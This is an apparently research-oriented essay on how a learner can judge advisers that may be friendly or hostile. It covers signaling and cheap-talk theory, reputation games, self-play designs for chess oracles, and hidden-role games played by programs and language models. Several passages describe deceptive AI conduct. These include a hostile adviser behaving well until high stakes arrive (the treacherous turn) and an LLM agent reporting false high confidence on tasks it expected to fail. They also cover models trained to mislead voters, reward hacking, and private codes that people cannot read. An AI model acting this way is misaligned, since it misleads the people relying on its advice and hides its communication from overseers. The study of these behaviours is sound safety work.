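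The friendly oracle has a better first move, which Miller and colleagues seem to have overlooked. It can name the door with the trap. The learner opens it without harm and cannot open it again, so it can safely follow the next suggestion to the great prize. A hostile oracle that copied this move would lose its only way to harm the learner, who would end with 0 instead of −9.8. The types therefore separate, and the learner forgoes only the small prize when the friendly oracle proves itself this way. Miller and colleagues' conclusion still holds if a trap opened first looks like an empty door, because the learner then cannot tell that the oracle named the trap.

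### What a signal has to cost

A signal of friendliness works only if a hostile adviser would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being trusted. A friendly adviser must lose less by sending it than it gains from being trusted, or it won't send it. In the door games, a hostile oracle's loss is how much better the learner does if the oracle sends the signal and is then ignored than if the oracle names an empty door. Its gain from being trusted is how much worse the learner then does by following the second suggestion instead of guessing.

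| Signal in the first round | Cost to a hostile oracle | Value of the trust it gains | Do the types separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great prize, no trap in the game | 8.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Great prize, trap in the game | 8.9 | 89.1 | No |
| The trap itself | 11.1 | 1.3 | Yes |

A hostile oracle loses the same amount by naming the great prize in both games, but the trap makes the learner's trust far more valuable to it. A helpful act that proves friendliness when little depends on the next piece of advice can therefore prove almost nothing when a lot does. Naming the trap works mainly because a hostile oracle can then do little with the trust it gains.

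Sobel traces the economic study of signals to Michael Spence's model of education. Employers cannot observe a worker's ability but can observe their schooling. Able workers find schooling easier, so they can get enough of it to set themselves apart, and employers pay them more. The model relies on the single-crossing condition. Under this condition, if a less able worker is willing to get extra schooling for a given rise in pay, a more able worker strictly prefers to do so.

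A friendly oracle cannot show that it is friendly through skill, because a hostile oracle finds good moves just as easily. The two differ in how much they gain from helping the learner, so the natural signal is help that is large compared with the harm that the learner's trust would later allow.

A signal can also be wasteful. In Sobel's standard version, every type except the lowest signals more than it would if the other side already knew its type. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example in the perhaps apocryphal story of Scaevola, a Roman captured while trying to kill an enemy king. He warned the king that Rome would keep sending assassins, then held his hand in a fire without showing pain to prove how determined Romans were. The king released him and offered peace.

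### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk consists of messages that need not be true and whose sending doesn't itself change the sender's payoff. Sobel notes that a cheap-talk game, if it has any equilibrium, always has a "babbling" one, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows and the listener ignores them. This holds even if the two have identical interests. Neither gains by changing alone, because the listener would ignore informative messages and has nothing to learn from the current ones.

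Sobel also shows that cheap talk can influence the listener only if different types of sender want different responses. If every type wants to be trusted, every type will send whichever message earns the most trust, and the listener will learn nothing about the sender's type from it. This makes Miller and colleagues' objection precise. The objection applies to the claim "I am friendly", and also to a persuasive explanation if a hostile oracle can produce an equally persuasive one. It would not apply to a password that only the learner and the friendly oracle knew, because a hostile oracle could not send it.

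Talk can be informative when the adviser has a known, limited bias. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case. Suppose a contractor knows the right boiler size for a house, a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The homeowner wants a boiler of size t, but the contractor wants to sell one of size t + 0.1. Each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the boiler's size and the size they prefer.

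The contractor cannot credibly report the exact size, because if the homeowner believed the report, the contractor would have a reason to add 0.1. But it can credibly say "small" when t is below 0.3 and "large" when t is above 0.3. The homeowner then chooses the average size for the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When t is 0.3, the contractor wants a boiler of size 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the smaller boiler when t is lower and the larger one when t is higher, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the contractor cannot credibly send even this rough message, and the homeowner learns nothing.

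Both sides in this model want a larger boiler for a larger house, so the contractor's advice carries some information. A hostile adviser shares no such interest with the learner, and its cheap talk would be useless if the learner knew it was hostile. A hostile adviser can exploit the learner's uncertainty about its aims, but that uncertainty also allows a friendly adviser to build a reputation.

### Friend or enemy

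*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a learner who doesn't know whether its adviser is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed. The adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when an enemy does better to give up its reputation by lying to a learner that has come to believe it.

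In a simplified version, the learner faces a question with two equally likely answers in each round. It gains 1 for the right answer and loses 1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns 0 on average. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains whatever the learner loses. The learner finds out the right answer after each round, so a single lie proves that the adviser is an enemy.

In the last round an enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies to any learner that would believe it. The learner should follow the advice only if the adviser is more likely to be a friend than an enemy. Working backwards from there gives an equilibrium for any number of rounds. With four rounds and a prior of only 0.1, it looks like this as long as the adviser has not yet lied:

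| Round | Probability that the adviser is a friend | How often the learner follows the advice | How often an enemy tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 44% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 38% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 0% |

In the first three rounds, an enemy tells the truth just often enough that the advice is right half the time overall. Each true answer therefore doubles the probability that the adviser is a friend. The learner's trust rises at the rate that makes an enemy do equally well by lying now or waiting. In round 3, for example, an enemy gains 0.5 on average by lying, while telling the truth loses it 0.5 but lets it gain 1 by lying in round 4. Fewer than 3% of enemies reach the last round without lying, but friends were rare to begin with, so one in five of the advisers who get that far is an enemy.

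A longer relationship makes a suspicious learner more willing to follow advice. With one round, the learner follows advice only if its prior that the adviser is friendly is above 50%. Each extra round halves this threshold, to 25% with two rounds, 12.5% with three and about 6% with four. But over the four rounds in the table, the learner gains only 0.075 on average, compared with 0.4 if it knew from the start whether the adviser was a friend.

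Equal stakes also discourage long deceptions. Once the learner always follows, an enemy loses 2 by telling the truth one more time, because the learner gains 1 instead of losing 1. A later lie gains the enemy only 1, so it has no reason to wait. Higher stakes later on give it a reason. Suppose there are two rounds, the prior is 0.3, and the second question is worth ten times as much as the first. An enemy then tells the truth in round 1 about 43% of the time. After a true answer, the learner should follow the next suggestion only 20% of the time, which is the 2 an enemy loses by telling the truth first divided by the 10 it could gain later. If the learner always followed after a true answer, every enemy would tell the truth in round 1.

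People seem to trust a clean record more than this logic justifies. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), people played a repeated game in which one round mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth until that round and then lied, which earned them more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the important round.

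In AI safety, Bostrom calls this pattern a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well at first to hide its aims and later acts on them. Miller and colleagues hope that experiments with chess oracles will let researchers observe something similar. Sobel's theory suggests that a hostile oracle should have the most to gain from behaving well when a much more important decision lies ahead, so an experiment that gives every decision the same weight could miss the behaviour.

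### Starting with small stakes

A learner that can choose the stakes can limit how much it loses to a hostile adviser. Suppose it risks 1 on the first suggestion, 2 on the second, 4 on the third and so on, and stops at the first lie. If the lie comes in the fourth round, the learner has won 7 and loses 8, for a total loss of 1. The total is the same whichever round the lie comes in. If the adviser tells the truth for ten rounds, the learner wins 1,023. With a prior of 0.3 that the adviser is friendly, the learner's expected winnings over ten rounds are at least 0.3 × 1,023 − 0.7, or about 306, whatever a hostile adviser does.

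The plan works because the learner's gains from true advice offset the added risk in the next round. This requires that lies be discovered before the next round and that a wrong answer lose the learner no more than a right one gains. If a wrong answer loses 100 times as much, the learner can raise the stake by only 1% per round without risking a net loss greater than the possible loss in the first round. Raising the stake a thousandfold then takes about 700 rounds instead of ten. Some decisions also have no low-stakes version. A patient can test a doctor's judgement on minor complaints, but a hostile doctor could treat those well and then do harm during an operation.

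### The threat to stop listening

All of these schemes assume that the learner stops listening once it catches a lie. The threat to stop listening may not be credible when the adviser's interests only partly conflict with the learner's. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026) studies an expert and a decision-maker who face a new decision in every round and have no other source of information. If the decision-maker threatens to ignore the expert forever after a single lie, and both believe the threat, the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker gets its best possible result.

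After a lie, however, carrying out the threat would hurt both the expert and the decision-maker. They would rather agree to start again, and an expert that expects this has less to fear from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore consider only plans that the expert and decision-maker would never both prefer to abandon partway through. They prove that under any such plan the decision-maker's payoff stays at least a fixed amount below its best possible result. The decision-maker does best with a compromise, such as one where the expert tells the truth and the decision-maker does not use the information entirely for its own benefit. For example, a politician who wants honest briefings from a civil servant may have to give way on some of the decisions.

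This result matters less for a fully hostile adviser. The learner loses whatever such an adviser gains from a new agreement, so the two have nothing to renegotiate. The threat is weakest against an adviser that is merely self-interested, such as a company that gives mostly good advice but also wants to sell its products. A learner could strengthen the threat by fixing its rule in software, provided nobody changes the software after the first lie.

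### Claims the learner can check

A hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can, except where claims come with proof. Sobel describes models in which senders can prove facts about themselves and cannot lie. If every sender wants the listener to think highly of it, the best type will prove its quality. The next best type then has a reason to do the same, since the listener would otherwise think it was worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to each lower type in turn, so all but the worst prove their quality, and the listener can treat silence as a bad sign.

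A chess oracle can sometimes prove that a move is good. If a move forces checkmate in three turns, the oracle can show the winning answer to every defence, and a competent player can check the analysis. A hostile oracle cannot produce such a proof for a losing move, so the player can safely follow the suggestion. However, the proof does not show that the oracle is friendly or that its next suggestion will be good, because a hostile oracle could prove one good move to gain trust for a bad one.

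Silence is also hard to interpret, because many of the best moves in chess have no proof short enough for a person to check. Another limit appears in Sobel's example of a pianist, who can prove by performing that she plays at least at a certain level, but may be unable to prove that she cannot play better, since listeners may suspect her of holding back. Similarly, an oracle can show that its move wins a pawn, but it cannot easily show that it isn't hiding a better one.

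### When honest advisers make mistakes

In the friend-or-enemy example, one false answer exposed an enemy because friends were never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information. A financial insider whose tip turns out to be wrong may have lied or made an honest mistake, so dishonest insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

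Suppose a learner is 80% sure that its adviser is a friend, that friends are wrong 10% of the time, and that enemies are wrong half the time. After one wrong answer, the learner should still think the adviser is a friend with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or about 44%. Dismissing any adviser after one error would therefore remove many friends, while a more forgiving rule would let enemies tell some lies without being dismissed.

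Wanting to look friendly can also make friendly advice worse. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser whose preferences are identical to the decision-maker's, but the decision-maker suspects that the adviser may be biased toward one option. When the truth favours that option, the adviser has a reason to lie to protect its reputation. If it cares enough about its reputation, it conveys no information. A friendly chess oracle could face the same pressure when the best move, such as a queen sacrifice, looks like sabotage.

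*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an adviser whose skill and honesty are both uncertain. A user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over time. The user sees the agent's result only if she hires it, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by talking her out of hiring it.

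Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself takes effort worth 4, and the agent charges 1. She should hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 70%. Suppose also that 60% of tasks are easy for the agent, and that it succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. In the last round, a strategic agent always reports high confidence. If the user thinks the agent is honest with probability 0.3, its chance of success after reporting high confidence is about 68%, so she should do the task herself. If she thinks it is honest with probability 0.5, the chance rises to 72.5%, and she should hire it. She should also hire it if the probability of honesty stays at 0.3 but 70% of tasks are easy for the agent, because greater skill makes up for some of the doubt about its honesty.

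Arghal and colleagues prove that in the two-round version, strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck, so a strategic agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation. In the model, strategic agents can also understate their confidence, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

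Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that any false report came from its incentives and not from a mistake about its own ability. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that reporting this way eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerates could not recover it.

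## How could learner and advisers be trained together by self-play?

Unlike the games in the previous section, chess is too large to solve by hand, so Miller and colleagues propose letting programs find good strategies by playing. Their design has four players, all programs: the learner, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent.

As in the original chess problem, the learner gets one of the two oracles at random and does not know which. Before each move the learner makes, the oracle sends it a message, which might be one suggested move, several, or suggestions with reasons. The oracles play better than the learner because they have more computing power. A program like AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the designers could, for example, let the oracles search many more positions than the learner.

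The opponent learns chess separately by playing against itself, and it does not learn from its games against the learner. An opponent that knew about the oracles would adapt to them, and the oracles would adapt in turn, which would make the game much harder to analyse. Such an opponent would also be a worse model of the case that interests Miller and colleagues. They expect people to ask a powerful oracle first about the natural world, where a disease, for example, does not change its behaviour because a doctor has an adviser.

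The learner and the opponent should be equally strong, so that any benefit from the oracle shows up in the results. The designers could train one chess program and use a copy of it for each role, but training with the oracles would probably change how well the learner plays by itself. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest testing the two without an oracle and adjusting their computing power until they play equally well.

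Nobody seems to have published a working version of this design. The closest work is on prover-verifier training, which rewards language models in a similar way, and on programs that play games with hidden teams.

### The training loop

Miller and colleagues describe the design only in words. It could be written out as follows:

The opponent first learns ordinary chess by self-play and is then frozen. The designer creates a learner L, a friendly oracle F and a hostile oracle H, then chooses p, the probability that the oracle is friendly, and tells L its value.

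Repeat for many games:
    With probability p, let A = F. Otherwise, let A = H.
    Do not tell L which oracle it has.

Until the game ends:
        On L's turn:
            L privately chooses a move.
            A sends L a message about the position.
            L plays its own move or one that A suggested.
        On the opponent's turn:
            The opponent plays a move.

Let r = 1 if L won, 0.5 for a draw and 0 if L lost.
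    Reward L with r.
    If A = F, reward F with r.
    If A = H, reward H with -r.
    Adjust L and A so that rewarded choices become more likely.

    From time to time, test L without an oracle and adjust its
    computing power until it scores 50% against the opponent.
```

Other rewards would produce other kinds of adviser. Miller and colleagues mention an oracle that is rewarded only if the opponent's queen gets captured at some point in the game. Its advice would often help the learner, but the oracle would also recommend capturing the queen even when that loses the game.

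So that researchers can detect the oracle's influence, the learner chooses a move before it sees the advice. It may then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one, so every switch is a sign of that influence. Miller and colleagues do not specify whether the oracle sees the first choice. The pseudocode hides that choice from the oracle, because a hostile oracle that saw the learner about to blunder could endorse the blunder.

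Counting switches could overstate a learner's trust in its oracle if the learner nearly always follows the oracle's advice. Such a learner rarely plays its own first choice, so training does little to keep those choices good. They would get worse and the learner would switch more often, even if it trusted the oracle no more than before. Researchers could prevent this by making it play its first choice on a random share of turns.

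Researchers could find the prior below which the learner ignores its oracle by repeating the training at many values of the prior p and comparing the learner's score with the 50% it gets alone. This takes many games, because the benefit of advice shrinks to zero as p approaches the threshold. Over 10,000 games without draws, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is half a percentage point, so a one-point benefit would be barely detectable.

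### A team that cannot recognise its own members

Because the opponent never changes, it is effectively part of the environment, like the rules of chess. This leaves three players who adapt. The learner and the friendly oracle form a team with the same payoff, and the hostile oracle gets the negative of that payoff. If W is the learner's average score with a given oracle, the team tries to maximise

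p × W(L, F) + (1 − p) × W(L, H),

while the hostile oracle tries to minimise it. The friendly oracle directly affects only the first term. But it can also help with the second, by behaving in a way that hostile oracles will not copy, so that the learner knows when to stop listening.

The learner and the friendly oracle have to improve together, so training could easily get stuck in the "babbling" equilibrium from the theory of cheap talk. At a prior of 0.3, a learner that cannot yet tell good advice from bad does better by refusing all advice, so it learns to refuse. The oracles' messages then no longer affect their rewards, so the oracles stop improving.

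One possible remedy is to start with a prior near 1 and lower it slowly, so that the learner knows how to use good advice before it has to guard against bad advice. Researchers could also start with a learner that ignores its oracle and raise the prior. If the learner stops listening when the prior falls to 20% but only starts listening when it rises to 40%, the training method has affected at least one of these thresholds, so neither can be taken as the point where advice becomes worth using.

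The strategies may also cycle without settling. In the earlier two-door game with a trap, the great prize keeps gaining and losing reliability as a sign of friendliness unless both sides randomise at particular rates. Programs that each respond to the other's latest strategy may never reach those rates.

A common response is fictitious play, in which each program trains against a mixture of the other's past strategies. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (2022) notes that it converges in cooperative games but can fail to do so in games with more players and strategies, including games with hidden types. The chess design is partly cooperative and partly hostile, so fictitious play might reduce the cycling without ending it.

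Even if training stabilizes, the learner may have adapted to only one hostile oracle. If that oracle set most of its traps with knight sacrifices, the learner could do well by distrusting knight sacrifices and little else. A better test is to freeze the learner and train new hostile oracles against it from different starting points. If it scores below 50% with them, it would have done better to ignore them.

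### Passwords and private codes

The learner and the friendly oracle could also succeed by recognising each other. Suppose both receive the same k random bits at the start of each game, perhaps because a programmer let them draw random numbers from the same source. The friendly oracle begins by sending these bits as a password. A hostile oracle has to guess them, and guesses correctly with probability 2^(−k).

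Suppose the learner obeys any oracle that gives the right password and otherwise plays alone. With the earlier chess numbers and a prior of 0.3, it wins

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−k)) = 0.65 − 0.35 × 2^(−k)

of its games. With ten bits, a hostile oracle guesses the password once in 1,024 games, and the learner wins 64.97%, almost as much as if it knew the oracle's type. It should also obey an oracle with the right password whenever the prior is above 1 / (2^k + 1), or about 0.1%.

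The experiment would therefore show that a learner can benefit from an oracle that is 99.9% likely to be hostile, but the result would apply only to the trained programs, because the learner would have learned nothing about judging advice. It would reject a friendly oracle from another laboratory that did not know the password, and nobody shares a secret with a powerful oracle before verifying its aims.

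A password that stays the same from game to game gives less protection. A hostile oracle that tries random messages finds a ten-bit password after about a thousand games on average, and then learns to use it. The learner and the friendly oracle then have a reason to change passwords. If researchers stop training just after a change, or train the hostile oracle less than the friendly one, the results will look better than they should.

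Ordinary advice can contain a code. Five suggested moves can appear in 120 different orders, so their order can carry almost seven bits. The choice between two equally good moves can carry another bit, and reasons written in sentences leave room for far more. Miller and colleagues want to know whether longer messages make an oracle more useful, but part of any benefit they found might come from the extra room for codes.

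*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the password result. It studies games between two teams in which only the hostile team knows who is on which side, and cites a version of the chess proposal with two advisers as an example. If the hostile team has to fix its strategy first, the other team can choose a long random passphrase and announce it at the start. Hostile players cannot know the passphrase, so everyone's team becomes public.

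Carminati and colleagues therefore analyse the opposite order, in which the hostile team knows the other side's whole strategy before choosing its own. They also don't let teammates share random numbers in advance, because even a small shared clue can decide a game. In their example, two friendly players and one hostile player vote to elect a winner. The friendly team can win at most two thirds of the time if both members hold identical cards, but it can always win if one card has an extra mark. Each friendly player announces whether their card has the mark. The hostile player can match only one of these two claims, so the friendly players vote for someone whose claim is unique, and that person is always on their side.

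For the chess experiment, this suggests giving each program its own source of random numbers and showing the hostile oracle everything the friendly one sees. It also supports testing a finished learner and friendly oracle against new hostile oracles trained specifically to exploit them.

### Lessons from coordination with strangers

Programs also develop private codes when none of them is hostile. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied programs that train separately and must cooperate the first time they meet. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

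Suppose two programs score only if they choose the same lever, and that nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. Programs that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Programs from separate training runs have probably settled on different levers, and if they choose among the nine at random, they score only 0.11 on average. They should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both distinguish from the others.

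Other-Play leads programs to this choice by shuffling the labels during training. In each practice game, lever 3 for one player may be lever 7 for the other, so always choosing lever 3 no longer helps. Formally, the method maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. They trained 12 programs with each method and then paired them with one another. They also trained some of the programs to predict whether a card was playable.

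| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

You could hardly predict the differences in the second column from the first. In one pair of self-play programs, one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other treated it as "play your second card".

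Other-Play also improved scores with human partners in a small trial. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The Other-Play program did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

The same test would work for chess oracles. Researchers could pair a learner from one training run with a friendly oracle from another. If the advice no longer helped, the original pair had probably relied on a private code. Preventing such codes is harder. Hu and colleagues found that one Other-Play program used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled. Chess also has few interchangeable parts. Researchers could shuffle arbitrary symbols in the messages, but a code based on choosing between two good moves would remain. Adding more partners may not be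 enough either, since Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi and these still cooperated poorly with strangers.

Later researchers refined the approach. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a rule for choosing between equally good Other-Play strategies. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) uses a neural network that must treat equivalent situations the same way.

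*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners who use them. People use many conventions, so an oracle that advises them can't avoid conventions altogether. The paper also describes a method in which each agent assumes that its partner's earlier actions were random. This removes hidden meanings, but it would suit a suspicious learner badly, because the learner can't judge whether the oracle is hostile without considering why it sent a message.

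### DeepRole, a program that learned whom to trust

The nearest working system is DeepRole, which plays the board game *The Resistance: Avalon* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019, *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*). In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know which side everyone is on, but only one Resistance player, called Merlin, does.

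Players take turns proposing two or three people for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. If a majority approves, each chosen player secretly picks success or failure. Resistance players have to pick success, but a single spy can make the mission fail. The spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. If three missions succeed, one of the spies, the Assassin, guesses who Merlin is. The spies win if the guess is right, and otherwise the Resistance wins.

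Like a friendly oracle, Merlin knows the right answer but has to influence people who cannot tell him from a spy. If his advice is too obviously good, however, the Assassin will identify him, a risk the chess oracle does not face.

DeepRole plans its moves with counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, a method that had worked well in poker. CFR simulates play and records how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This difference is the action's regret, and CFR chooses actions with more accumulated regret more often. For example, if a spy's accumulated regret is 3 for sabotaging a mission and 1 for letting it succeed, the spy will sabotage the mission 75% of the time in the next simulation.

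The program also keeps a probability for each of the 60 ways to assign the roles. After a vote or a mission, it updates these with Bayes' rule, based on how likely players with those roles would be to act as they did. Because this calculation treats each player separately, it can give some probability to impossible cases. For example, if players 1 and 5 go on a mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a spy, so DeepRole gives zero probability to the 18 assignments that put both in the Resistance.

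Avalon is too large for CFR to search to the end. Serrino and colleagues calculate that players can face at least 10^56 distinct situations, compared with about 10^47 positions in chess. DeepRole therefore searches only part of the way ahead and uses neural networks to estimate each side's chances from there. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and proposals in the current round.

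Serrino and colleagues trained the networks by working backwards, much as in the earlier four-round reputation game. They began with the last stage, where CFR can calculate the outcome directly, and used the finished networks to train those for the stage before. For each network, they sampled 120,000 situations and ran CFR for 1,500 iterations on each. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no human games.

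They then tested DeepRole in 2,189 games with people on a website for Avalon players. The table shows how often the fifth player's team won, depending on who the other four players were.

| Fifth player | With four DeepRole programs | With four people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Person | 38.8% | 48.1% |

DeepRole was the better fifth player in both cases. But the 60% figure comes from only 80 games and has a standard error of 5.5 points, so DeepRole's 12-point lead over people is only about two standard errors. It also did better both as a Resistance player and as a spy, but each lead is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. The people also knew which players were programs.

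These results show that a program can learn through self-play to deal with hidden enemies and then cooperate with strangers. But DeepRole neither sent nor read chat messages, so the results do not show that a program can judge advice given in words. DeepRole judged players by their proposals, votes and missions, all of which have consequences in the game. This may have helped it play with people, because it had less room to develop a private code. It was also no more skilled than the programs it trained with, whereas a chess learner faces oracles much stronger than itself.

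Serrino and colleagues could not guarantee that training would reach an equilibrium, because CFR provably does so in two-player zero-sum games but not always in games with more players. In the chess design, freezing the friendly oracle would leave a two-player zero-sum game between the learner and the hostile oracle. The guarantee would apply to that stage if chess were small enough for CFR, but not to training the learner and the friendly oracle together.

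### How well could a perfect team do?

Carminati and colleagues calculated exact results for small versions of Avalon, assuming that players can send one another private messages and that the spies know the Resistance's strategy. With five players, the Resistance then wins the following share of games:

| Version | Resistance wins |
|---|---|
| No Merlin | 30.0% |
| Merlin sees both spies | 66.7% |
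| Merlin sees one of the two spies | 41.0% |
| Merlin sees neither spy | 27.8% |

A well-informed friend can therefore more than double the team's chances of winning, even though the others do not know at first who that friend is. The team does slightly worse with a Merlin who sees neither spy than with no Merlin, presumably because he knows nothing useful and the spies can still win by guessing who he is.

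The Resistance would win 66.7% of games if it always won the missions and the Assassin had to guess among its three members. When five DeepRole programs played one another under the same roles, the Resistance won only 34.4%. Imperfect play may explain some of this gap, but DeepRole also couldn't send messages, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The optimal strategy relies on secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let people calculate something together without revealing their private information. The players use it to imitate a trusted mediator who collects everyone's private information and recommends what to do. This works as long as hostile players are a minority. Carminati and colleagues conclude that optimal communication in such games probably doesn't look like natural language. Self-play that came close to the optimum could therefore produce a learner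 and a friendly oracle whose messages people couldn't understand.

In the chess version with two advisers, the learner could act as the mediator, because everyone knows which side it is on. But Carminati and colleagues assume that players have unlimited computing power. A learner with that power would not need advice about chess, because all the information is on the board. Applying their results would require treating the oracle's calculations as private information, for instance by assuming that only the advisers know the true value of each move.

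### Language models in hidden-role games

Unlike DeepRole, language models can accuse, defend and lie in ordinary sentences. Researchers have begun to train them in social deduction games, as in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding a model only for winning is enough, as the chess design assumes. They trained one player at a time in six games, and the other players were language models that did not change.

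The results were unreliable. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden wolves, the average reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) rose as high as 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. With only one result at the end of a game, it is hard to tell which of the player's many statements and votes helped. Training a chess oracle would have the same problem, because the oracle sends dozens of messages before it gets a single reward.

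When Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for four Avalon roles, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its reward often depends on one decision, its guess at which player is Merlin. The trained Assassin also said less, often giving short, agreeable replies during the missions and concentrating on the final guess. A hostile oracle might similarly learn to give unremarkable advice until a decisive move.

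Training worked better when Zhang and colleagues rewarded particular skills. One model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's team rose from 55% to 78%. To train influence, the researchers had the other players vote on a proposed mission before and after the model's message, much as Miller and colleagues would compare the learner's moves before and after advice. All five models improved at producing the intended result, by 10.6 to 21.3 points.

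They also trained models to protect a hidden werewolf by turning votes against an innocent player, which is close to training a hostile adviser. All five improved, but the gains ranged from 2.1 to 28.7 points. This suggests that rewarding influence can teach models to mislead others.

Persuasion can also hurt a player's own side. In Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues instructed one small model, without further training, to plan how to influence others, and its side's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to track who was likely to be a werewolf, the rate rose to 34%. A friendly adviser can thus do harm if it is persuasive but has poor judgment.

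In a further experiment, they trained all players on one side together, with rewards for identifying roles and influencing votes. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The trained players may have learned to reason better, but they may also have learned the weaknesses of opponents that did not adapt or, because one model controlled the whole side, developed a private code. Tests with new opponents and separately trained teammates would help distinguish these explanations. The paper also appears unfinished, as one of its training curves is described as a placeholder.

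Models seem to do better as the deceivers. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent based on a small model played Avalon against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It won 64% of its games on the evil side and 27% on the good side. The paper attributes this gap to the game's structure, since good players have to infer roles from sparse evidence while evil players start out coordinated. But calculations by Carminati and colleagues show that a good side with Merlin can win at least two thirds of five- and six-player games if it communicates optimally. The good side's disadvantage may therefore come partly from how current models communicate.

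These experiments mostly train one side at a time, whereas the chess design trains friendly and hostile players together. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the chess design by having a single model play every role in a conversation, including both sides in Werewolf. The model receives a single reward at the end, so the method estimates how much each turn contributed to it, and then how much each word did. The paper reports problems with reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended, and proposes filtering out low-quality turns.

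Using one model for every role in the chess design would also make a fixed password between the learner and the friendly oracle useless, because the hostile oracle would share the friendly one's network and could produce any password it had learned. The hostile oracle still would not have a secret that the program gave only to the learner and the friendly oracle at the start of each game.

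## What happens when a verifier is trained on helpful and deceptive answers?

Prover-verifier games come closest so far to a trained version of the chess problem. A prover argues for an answer, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced them with yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes. The prover is therefore a friendly adviser when the true answer is yes and a hostile one when it is no, and the verifier can't know which it faces without answering the question.

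In one task, the verifier must decide whether a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares contains a plus of a certain colour, but it can look at only part of the grid. The prover sees the whole grid and suggests where to look. If there is such a plus, the prover sends the plus's position. Otherwise it sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find, and a well-trained verifier looks there and answers no.

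A good verifier is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can ever convince it of a false one. Neither property is enough alone, since a useless verifier could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. In the earlier example of a chess player with an imperfect check, the check would be complete if it approved every good suggestion and sound if it approved no bad ones.

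### Who commits first

Whether training can produce such a verifier depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any pattern in the messages that correlates with the true answer, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone". The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise its best rule is to give the right answer to that question, and it doesn't learn how to check answers.

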